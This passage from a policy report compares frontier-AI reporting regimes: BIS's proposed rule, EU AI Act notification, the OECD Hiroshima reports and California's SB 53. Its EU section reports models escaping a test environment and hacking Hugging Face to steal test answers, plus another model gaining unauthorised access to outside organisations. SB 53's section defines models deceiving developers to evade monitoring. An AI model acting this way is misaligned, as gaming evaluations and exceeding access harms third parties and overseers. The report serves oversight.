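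The industry groups mainly asked for less frequent reporting. The Chamber wanted annual reports, SIIA and CCIA wanted semi-annual or annual ones, and Anthropic wanted semi-annual ones. CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. BIS defended the quarterly schedule as a way to get timely information while giving companies predictable filing dates.

Less frequent filing would have made the rule less useful as a source of advance notice. If companies looked six months ahead but filed only once a year, BIS would get no advance notice of runs that they planned after the filing date and started in the second half of the year. Semi-annual filing would in principle close that gap, but each planned run would appear in only one notice before it started. Under the quarterly schedule, most planned runs would have appeared in two, so BIS could have seen which had grown, been delayed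 or been dropped.

Supporters of the rule thought that even quarterly filing was too slow. MIRI pointed out that the gap between deadlines might tempt laboratories to start risky runs right after filing, and wanted companies to report unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week. IAPS asked for similar ad hoc reports. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was more concerned about surprises in a model's behaviour. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, asked on its behalf that companies report unforeseen capabilities within a week of discovering them.

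A few comments questioned the compute trigger itself. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) called compute a poor measure of risk and preferred thresholds based on performance. It also said that it may be unclear who "owns" or "possesses" the weights in open-source projects, where many people contribute informally and across borders. MIRI accepted that compute was imperfect but knew of no better measure.

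### A register of planned training runs?

The proposed rule had the features that are hardest to add later. Everyone under US jurisdiction who planned a run would have had to notify BIS in advance and send regular updates. Bullock notes that companies that failed to comply could have faced civil and criminal penalties. Together with the draft rule on cloud companies, it would have covered US developers and many foreign ones, missing mainly foreign companies that trained on machines outside the US cloud. With 15 companies at most, a few officials could have kept the list in a spreadsheet.

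But the rule did not specify what an entry would contain. The quarterly email had to identify the planned activities, but it did not have to include a compute estimate, a start date or a name for the model. The four subjects of the questions did not cover these details either. BIS could still have asked for them, because it was free to set the questions and the form of the answers. The register would then have depended on a questionnaire that BIS could change at any time. SIIA wanted more open-ended answers on safety practices, which are hard to compare across companies. But it also asked BIS to use a consistent method for compute and to align its reporting with foreign rules, including those under the EU's AI Act. These two changes would have made the filings easier to combine with those of other countries.

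The text was also unclear about past runs. BIS's introduction to the rule described reports on both plans and activities during the past quarter, but the instructions for the email mention only plans. A company with a large enough cluster could start and finish a run of 10^26 operations between two filing dates, and it is uncertain whether any notice would have included that run. Chaudhry asked BIS to have companies include past activities in their first filing.

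BIS would also have had few ways to check what companies told it. One was to use the cluster reports, since a company that owned enough machines for a frontier training run but never announced one would stand out. Yet all four subjects concerned models, and MIRI recommended a fifth on the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters. Chaudhry proposed a registry of the chips themselves. Developers would name the hardware they had used, chip makers would report large sales, and data centres would report the number and type of their chips, so that BIS could compare the three.

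BIS's proposed reporting rule never came into force. The only collection that BIS described in its notice was the January 2024 survey. The proposed rule would have covered companies' plans for the next six months. By that standard, any training plans in the survey were due for an update by the end of July 2024, more than a month before BIS published the proposal.

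## EU notification of models with systemic risk, 2024 to 2026

Articles 51 and 52 of the EU's AI Act place a standing duty on developers to tell an authority about very large models, in many cases before training begins. The US only proposed such a duty. The EU duty covers developers anywhere in the world that put their models on the European market. It has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

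### Which models count

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it is at least as capable as today's leading models. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Under Article 51, a model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless its developer shows otherwise. The European Commission can change this threshold without a new law, and can add benchmarks to it. A Commission factsheet describes the threshold as "currently under review".

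Specialised models, such as chess programs and weather models, are outside the category, however large they are. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The trigger that BIS proposed in 2024 would have covered specialised models too, if they were large enough.

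The filing must come from the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a model through an API counts as placing it on the market, and so does offering it as a free download if that is part of a commercial activity. Providers outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but they lose that exemption if their model poses systemic risk. A Chinese laboratory that publishes the parameters of a very large model for use in Europe would therefore have to notify the European Commission itself, whereas the filing in China might name only the company that runs the model as a service.

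### When a planned run triggers a notice

Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act) justifies the second trigger on the grounds that developers allocate computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

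The Commission goes further in its guidelines and asks developers to estimate a model's total compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week notification period begins. Otherwise, the developer has to track actual and expected compute for as long as it works on the model, and notify the Commission once it becomes clear that the total will cross the threshold.

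Suppose a developer estimates on March 2 that a training run will use 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Its notice is due by March 16, even if the run will not start until May. A second developer estimates 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and starts training without notifying anyone. On July 10 it decides to extend the run, which will bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so its notice is due by July 24.

This system avoids one weakness of the BIS proposal, the three-month gap between filing dates. But a developer that leaves its estimate until the day before the run can notify the Commission almost two weeks after training has begun, and only the developer knows when it made the estimate.

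The EU system also has no equivalent of BIS's quarterly updates. The guidelines' section on notification does not require developers to correct their estimates at regular intervals or to report postponed or cancelled runs. A registry entry copied from a notice could therefore go out of date without anyone breaking the rules.

### Two facts and a secure platform

The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For a model above the compute threshold, the guidelines list two items in particular:

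- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25)
- a description of how the developer arrived at the estimate, including any approximations

This is much less than BIS would have asked for, but it includes a compute figure, which China's filings lack and BIS's quarterly email did not have to contain. The Commission's guidance on estimating compute should also make figures from different companies roughly comparable. A registry would still need the dates of the run, the location of the computers, and an identifier that a regulator in another country would recognise, none of which the guidelines require.

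Developers send the notice through EU SEND, a platform the Commission uses to protect the confidentiality and integrity of documents and to confirm who sent them. SIIA had asked BIS for a similar secure portal. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers must also use EU SEND for requests for reassessment, reports of serious incidents and the longer safety documents described below. One office therefore receives all these documents through one channel, although the Act's confidentiality rules limit what it may pass on.

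### Arguing that a model is not risky

A provider can attach arguments that its model does not pose systemic risks despite crossing the threshold, but the burden of proof is on the provider. It should include benchmark results or, if the model is not finished, forecasts of them. The Commission strongly advises adding any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the training techniques and the tools it is expected to use.

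A developer's most obvious argument against the classification is that its model is not among the most advanced. This argument should become easier to make for models just above 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level and will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. Promising good safeguards will not help, because the Commission believes that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce, so the developer should have to keep assessing those risks.

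The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it must send the provider a draft of the decision and hear its reply. If it accepts them, the model is no longer classified as having systemic risk, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to be wrong.

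A registry that draws on these notices may get the most detail about the least important models. A developer contesting a model's classification has reason to reveal its size, data and expected abilities, while one that accepts the classification of its flagship model need only give a compute figure and explain it.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also put a model in the category itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Annex XIII of the Act sets out the criteria, which the law firm WilmerHale (2025) lists as the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can therefore be included because it is unusually capable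 or a great many businesses rely on it.

A provider whose model has been designated can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission confirms the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments, did not change this procedure, which is the same in the original Act and in the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the law as it stood on July 27, 2026.

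The Commission may also designate a model because its provider failed to notify the Commission about it. The provider may then be fined, and its duties date back to when the model first met the condition. If the model is designated under Annex XIII, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. A developer therefore gains no legal advantage by not notifying, but the Commission must first discover the model, which is much easier when the model is on sale than when it is in training.

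### The longer reports under the code of practice

The notice contains little safety information. Developers provide more under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code they can sign to help demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Steptoe, another law firm, describes two main documents that companies send to the AI Office. The first is a framework that explains how the company assesses and manages risks across its models. The second is a report on each model, which the company must write before placing the model on the EU market and then keep up to date.

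Signatories also promise to estimate in the framework when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. These forecasts extend further ahead than notices about planned runs, but they concern capabilities and need not identify any particular run.

| Document | Who sends it | When | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | All providers of models above the threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it or learning that the model will | Compute estimate and method |
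| Safety and security framework | Signatories of the code's safety chapter | Once adopted | How the company manages risk, with forecasts |
| Model report | Signatories of the code's safety chapter | Before the model reaches the EU market, with later updates | One model's risks and safeguards |
| Serious incident report | All providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | What happened and possible corrections |

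Companies that do not sign the code have to tell the AI Office how they intend to comply with the Act by other means.

The model reports are harder to compare than the notices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the code specifies the stages at which developers must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant. One of the paper's examples is OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but a company that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for the same behaviour. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgments, so that companies have to explain each one.

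A registry of training runs could operate without the model reports, most of which would arrive after the main run. The reports would be more useful in a registry of finished models, but it would probably have to store them as documents because their test scores do not fit neatly into database columns.

### A cooperative year, then formal requests

During the first year, the AI Office could not open enforcement actions and relied on "technical compliance dialogues", informal discussions between its staff and a developer about what the Act requires. In answers that the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* summarised in June 2026, the office called these dialogues its primary tool and said it expected them to intensify after August.

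Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has also had formal powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or have outside experts do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, predicted that the office would use these powers only where dialogue had failed to resolve its concerns.

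Formal requests for information followed within weeks. The AI Office sent the first on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm acts as the EU representative of several AI developers. Mätzler writes that the office's approach had been very cooperative until then, but that it now expected companies to have checked whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents and protect against theft.

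The Commission's public tone hardened in September, after several incidents involving AI agents. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Regnier also mentioned the power to recall models.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Until then, an older model may be missing from the AI Office's records even if its compute was well above the threshold.

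Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough people. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Five members of the European Parliament from several parties had warned the Commission in May 2026 that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was hiring another 38 people. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that complaints about the pace and resourcing of enforcement continued into October.

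The shortage may not matter much for handling the notices, since an official can read a compute estimate and a description of the method in an afternoon. Checking the estimate against evidence would take longer, and so would looking for developers that should have filed but did not.

### No public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. Sixteen months after the duty to notify began, neither a list nor the number of models that developers have notified appears to be public.

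The AI Office must have at least a working list of its own, because it knew which companies to send the extra questions to in August. But there is little evidence of how long the list is. 张颖 (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reported that more than 30 providers had received requests for information and that the Commission had not released their names. That figure includes companies whose models are too small to require notification, and some of the others may have several models above the threshold. KIberblick reports that in September the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models involved in the recent incidents were available in the EU.

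Some of this secrecy is legitimate. A list that included models still in training would reveal companies' plans to competitors, and the Commission can justify leaving those models out under the exception for confidential business information. It seems to have less reason to withhold the names of models that anyone in Europe can already use. China publishes the names of more than a thousand filed services, although its filing system is otherwise much less suited to frontier models.

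Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the compute figures could stay with the AI Office. An international body compiling a registry from public information would then know which models the Commission considered to pose systemic risk, but not how large they were or when their developers trained them.

### Did the Act cover the Hugging Face breach?

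In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to The Next Web, they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had seen models escaping the test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

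One of the models was Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. But as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI's own investigation found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. If so, the Act might not have applied to that research model, and OpenAI might never have had to notify the Commission of it.

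The law's text gives good grounds for reading the notification duty as excluding models not yet on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, an annotated copy of the law, defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. It defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and only providers have to notify. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model's release.

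The guidelines are hard to reconcile with an exemption for every unreleased model. Under them, a model's life begins with the main pre-training run, and developers have to assess and reduce its risks from then on. The notice may be due before training is complete. Such a broad exemption would also leave the recital about notifying the Commission during training with almost no purpose, since hardly any developer puts a model on the market before finishing the main run. The Commission's reading therefore seems better for models that a company intends to release in Europe, but it is not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

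The guidelines could also reach some models that a company never means to release. The Commission treats everything that a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, including later versions. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a model on the EU market, the two would share one notification and one set of duties, whatever OpenAI called them internally. This approach suits a registry of training runs, because each entry would correspond to one large run and everything derived from it. (Separate rules apply when another company modifies the model.)

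The hardest case is a model that comes from a separate training run and stays inside the company. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four ways to interpret the Act as covering models that a company uses only internally. The memo also examines the main objections, which rest on the exemptions for scientific research and for work before release. Andrš warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. These arguments are strongest for a finished model that a company uses in its everyday work, and weaker for a model still being tested, which the exemptions most plainly describe.

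The duty to report incidents raises a similar problem. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under the Act, but that developers may not have to report similar incidents in future. The duty may have applied because Sol was involved, if Sol was already on the EU market. It is much less clear that OpenAI would have to report an identical breach by the research model alone.

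OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, according to Bastians and Herbosch, but Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true, because a report to the AI Office does not automatically reach Parliament.

The Commission has so far acted as if it has authority over the companies, whatever each model's status. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, describes requests for information about the Hugging Face breach and about an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor their models' use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face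 first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

Even a notice filed on time would not have warned the AI Office about the breach, because it would have given the model's size but not the tests OpenAI planned to run or the safeguards around them. The larger problem for a registry is that the duty depends on a company's plans for the European market. A developer that trains a model for its own research and only later decides to sell it in Europe could argue that it had nothing to notify during the run. The AI Office would then learn of the run after it had ended.

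## The OECD's Hiroshima Process reports, 2025 to 2026

The OECD's reporting scheme is voluntary. Companies that take part answer the same questions wherever they and their customers are, and the OECD publishes every answer. By contrast, a developer must notify the European Commission only if it plans to put its model on the European market.

### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That December, its digital ministers adopted a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The actions include looking for risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognise AI-generated content, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

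The code is voluntary, and the G7 needed a way to find out who was following it. The governments promised one in the Trento Declaration in March 2024. They then asked the OECD to design it, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), which the British government published. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft that summer, according to the timeline in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The OECD opened the scheme on February 7, 2025, and the launch notice, OECD (2025), invited the first reports by April 15.

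The OECD accepts reports from organisations in its member countries, members of the Global Partnership on AI (a related group of governments), and countries that have adhered to its Recommendation on AI. An organisation must answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that no question is blank and that the links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD then publishes the report in full under the organisation's name.

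The OECD may also ask for an extra submission between reports, or for supporting information that it does not publish. If an organisation ignores such a request, lets more than a year pass between reports or acts contrary to its own report, the OECD may remove it from a web page that displays participants' names and logos. The rules list no other penalty.

### Seven parts and no question about compute

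The OECD's 2025 form, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven parts, most of them answered in free text. The OECD replaced it on May 28, 2026, at an event alongside a G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. The new form, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, keeps the seven parts but has 31 numbered questions, many with tick boxes and follow-up questions.

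| Part | Questions in 2025 | Questions in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification | 8 | 6 | How the organisation classifies risks, tests for them and hears about them from outsiders |
| 2. Risk management and security | 8 | 8 | Protection of model weights, personal data and copyright; since 2026, controls on AI agents |
| 3. Transparency | 5 | 6 | What it publishes about abilities, limits, test results and training data |
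| 4. Governance and incidents | 8 | 5 | Who is responsible for AI risk, how staff are trained, what happens to incident records |
| 5. Content authentication | 2 | 2 | Notices to users, labels and watermarks |
| 6. Safety research | 4 | 2 | Research and investment in safety and in social or environmental effects |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 2 | Digital literacy and projects for public benefit |

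In version 2.0, an organisation first states whether it develops models, builds applications or uses AI systems, and the OECD marks the questions it recommends for each role. The new details relevant to frontier models include a box that developers can tick if they have defined levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers also report whether a government AI safety institute has taken part in testing.

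Neither version has a question that asks for training compute, a model's number of parameters, the dates of a training run or a list of the organisation's models. The closest match is a tick-box in question 29 of version 2.0, about research or investment in environmental matters such as energy use and "computational efficiency". An organisation could answer every question correctly without revealing that it had trained a frontier model.

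The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that filing takes three to four hours, whereas BIS expected its survey to take up to 15 companies 5,000 hours a year.

### Who filed and who stayed out

At the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list had 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Most of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
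|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed reports in 2025. At least three of them (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) filed again in 2026, and the Canadian developer Cohere filed for the first time. No report from Meta, xAI, France's Mistral or any Chinese developer appears in either year.

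Most of the other participants have nothing to do with frontier models. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which has filed in both years.

Pledges have not reliably predicted who files. When version 2.0 launched, more than 50 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral, had promised to use it, according to OECD (2026). Six months later, the list had no report from Mistral and only the October 2025 report from Amazon. Both can still file, because the OECD accepts reports year-round.

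### What the OECD found in the first reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, covers the first 20 organisations to report. Larger technology companies had more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole, according to an OECD press release (2025). Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, according to the summary *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Companies with consumer products tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly put this information in contracts. Some large organisations used watermarks or similar tools, but few others did. An earlier OECD blog post, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, found that openness about training data was inconsistent.

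Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, highlighted the emphasis on EU legislation as an influence on how the companies govern AI. That is mildly encouraging for a registry, because companies that already organise their work around EU law would find it easier to supply the same facts elsewhere.

All of these findings concern practices. The OECD could not have worked out from the answers how many frontier models the 20 organisations had trained, or how large those models were.

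### The same questions, answered differently

The answers are hard to compare, even on the topics the OECD asked about. The OECD's first question in 2025 was how each organisation defines and classifies AI risks. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence, which begins "Please see the 'Risk Identification' section of our Transparency Hub". Most of its other answers also refer readers to that website. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in several paragraphs, explaining, for instance, that OpenAI will not release a model it rates "High" for capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks.

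Anthropic's website may well have had equally detailed rules, but websites change, and someone comparing the two companies in a later year might not find the text Anthropic meant. The two reports are easiest to compare on the OECD's yes-or-no questions. Both companies answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks, but that answer reveals very little about either.

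Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) gives the length of each report. Anthropic's has 10 pages, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports that had arrived by late November 2025 and found that 13 described the whole company, 10 mixed company policy with material on particular models, and only one concentrated on models. Most did not clearly separate what the organisation already did from what it planned to do, and they rarely included figures such as error rates. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's contributors has since joined Amazon's cloud business.)

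Outsiders can check little of what the reports say. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that "testing occurs in environments which meet high security standards". Nobody at the OECD had checked this answer, and readers had no way to check it. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment 15 months later, in the Hugging Face breach. Because of that gap, and because the answer was not about any particular evaluation, the breach does not prove that the answer was false when OpenAI gave it.

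Version 2.0 covers this point more precisely by letting a company tick separate boxes for isolating its test network and for restricting outbound internet access. But a tick describes the company's general practice, and the precautions around one evaluation may be weaker.

### What a registry could take over

The scheme's administration would be its most useful contribution to an international registry. In two years the OECD has collected 60 reports from organisations in 11 countries through one website, and the public can search them by keyword, country and period. The process also has political support. By January 2026 its Friends Group, which the G7 countries set up to widen its reach, had 57 member countries, and the Paris Declaration of November 2026 cites the process.

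A simple extension could add boxes for a model's name, its training compute and the dates of the run, directed only to organisations that tick "model developer". The OECD already recommends the question about training data sources to model developers alone. In principle, it could also use its right to request unpublished information and extra submissions to cover a run that begins between two annual reports.

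Some companies would welcome a bigger role for the scheme. Amanda Craig, a policy director at Microsoft, said in the OECD's September 2025 press release that it could streamline reporting and help companies align with new expectations. A single form would save work for a company that files in Brussels, Sacramento and elsewhere. *From black box AI to operational AI transparency*, another post on the OECD's site, calls for voluntary mechanisms of this kind to include the companies that provide computing infrastructure. If those companies reported large training jobs, a registry could compare their figures with the developers' own.

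Bogen and colleagues proposed several changes in January 2026:

- separate guidance for developers, deployers and small companies, with a mix of structured and open questions
- a minimum level of detail for some answers
- a statement of whether anyone independent has audited parts of the report, and what they found
- eligibility for organisations in 13 countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, whose governments support the process but whose companies cannot file
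- updates after a major incident or a significant jump in capability, instead of on a rigid schedule

Version 2.0, which came out four months later, has the separate roles and the structured questions. The OECD kept the annual cycle, and version 2.0 has no question about whether anyone has audited the report. Reports tied to jumps in capability would be more useful to a registry than annual ones, but they would still arrive after training.

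### Why a public form is a poor place for training plans

The main obstacle to adding training runs to these reports is that the reports are public. The OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary information, and it does not redact what they send. The size and date of a planned run are the kind of facts that developers keep from competitors. Adding a compute field to the public form might produce figures for some released models, but developers would have good reason to leave out the runs that a registry most needs to record in advance.

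A confidential annex would avoid this problem but create others. The OECD's published rules mention unpublished information in a single line and give no procedure for storing it, restricting access to it or passing it to governments. BIS and the European Commission both had laws to back their promises of confidentiality.

The OECD also cannot make anyone file. Some developers that a registry would need are missing from its list, and a developer that wants to keep a training run secret loses little by giving up a logo on a web page. Harder questions might drive away current participants too. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, and several participants objected strongly. They argued that simple rankings could discourage participation and lead companies to write their reports to score well, according to the blog post that describes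 the meeting, also called *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. If companies resist having their published answers scored, they are unlikely to volunteer a schedule of future training runs.

The press release by OECD (2026) presents version 2.0 of the scheme as a way to reach beyond large model developers, particularly to small and medium-sized companies. That makes sense for spreading good practice, but a registry of frontier models needs complete answers from perhaps a dozen developers, and reports from another hundred small firms would not make up for a missing report from one of them.

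There is a case for leaving the public reports as they are. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour confidential disclosure, which cannot by itself create public trust. If the OECD made its questionnaire a confidential filing, customers and researchers would lose one of the few documents in which companies from different countries publicly answer the same questions.

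A filing separate from the Hiroshima reports would serve a registry better. Governments would require it under their own laws and collect it in confidence, and they could share an agreed part of each entry with the OECD. The OECD would need new rules and secure systems, but it would not have to persuade each developer to take part.

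## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, 2025 to 2026

California law requires companies to disclose some of the information they report voluntarily to the OECD. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of frontier models must publish safety documents and report certain incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

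SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed bill would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a means of full shutdown in place before training.

### Who has to comply

The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a compute test and a revenue test. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much compute. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

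The definitions do not mention where a developer has its offices or computers, so a company in Paris or Hangzhou could meet them. However, California would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no business in the state.

Revenue is an odd way to identify the most important developers. A young laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a frontier model and still earn far less than $500 million a year. It would have to publish only a short report when it released the model, and it would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so, because the law's penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for that penalty.

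| Document | Who | When | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Always available, with a review at least once a year | Developer's website |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Developer's website |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | OES, in confidence |
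| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | OES, in confidence |

### What developers publish

In its safety framework, a company explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers the capability levels at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards applied at those levels, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights and the response to incidents. It also covers models used only within the company, including the risk that such a model gets around oversight. The company chooses its own methods but must follow them. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

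Every frontier developer publishes the transparency report when it releases a model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on those uses. Large frontier developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a system card, the longer document that companies often publish with a new model.

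Neither document has to include training compute, the number of parameters or the dates of the training run. A transparency report does indicate that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the duty to publish one applies only above that threshold. But companies also publish system cards for smaller models, so a registry could rely on this only if the developer stated that it was publishing the card to comply with SB 53. California keeps no central list of the reports, so someone compiling a registry would have to check each developer's website.

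These documents should be more reliable than the OECD reports. A large frontier developer can be fined for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for redacting allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could request it.

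### What OES receives

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user.

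Large frontier developers send OES a summary of any assessment they make of such risks from internal use. This covers part of what China's rules leave out and the EU's may leave out. However, the law does not prescribe the summary's contents, so developers need not name the model or state its size. The word "any" could also let a developer that made no assessment in a quarter send nothing.

Incident reports have a narrower scope than their name suggests. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

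- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

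A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. OES's form must include fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend its report when it learns more, but does not have to.

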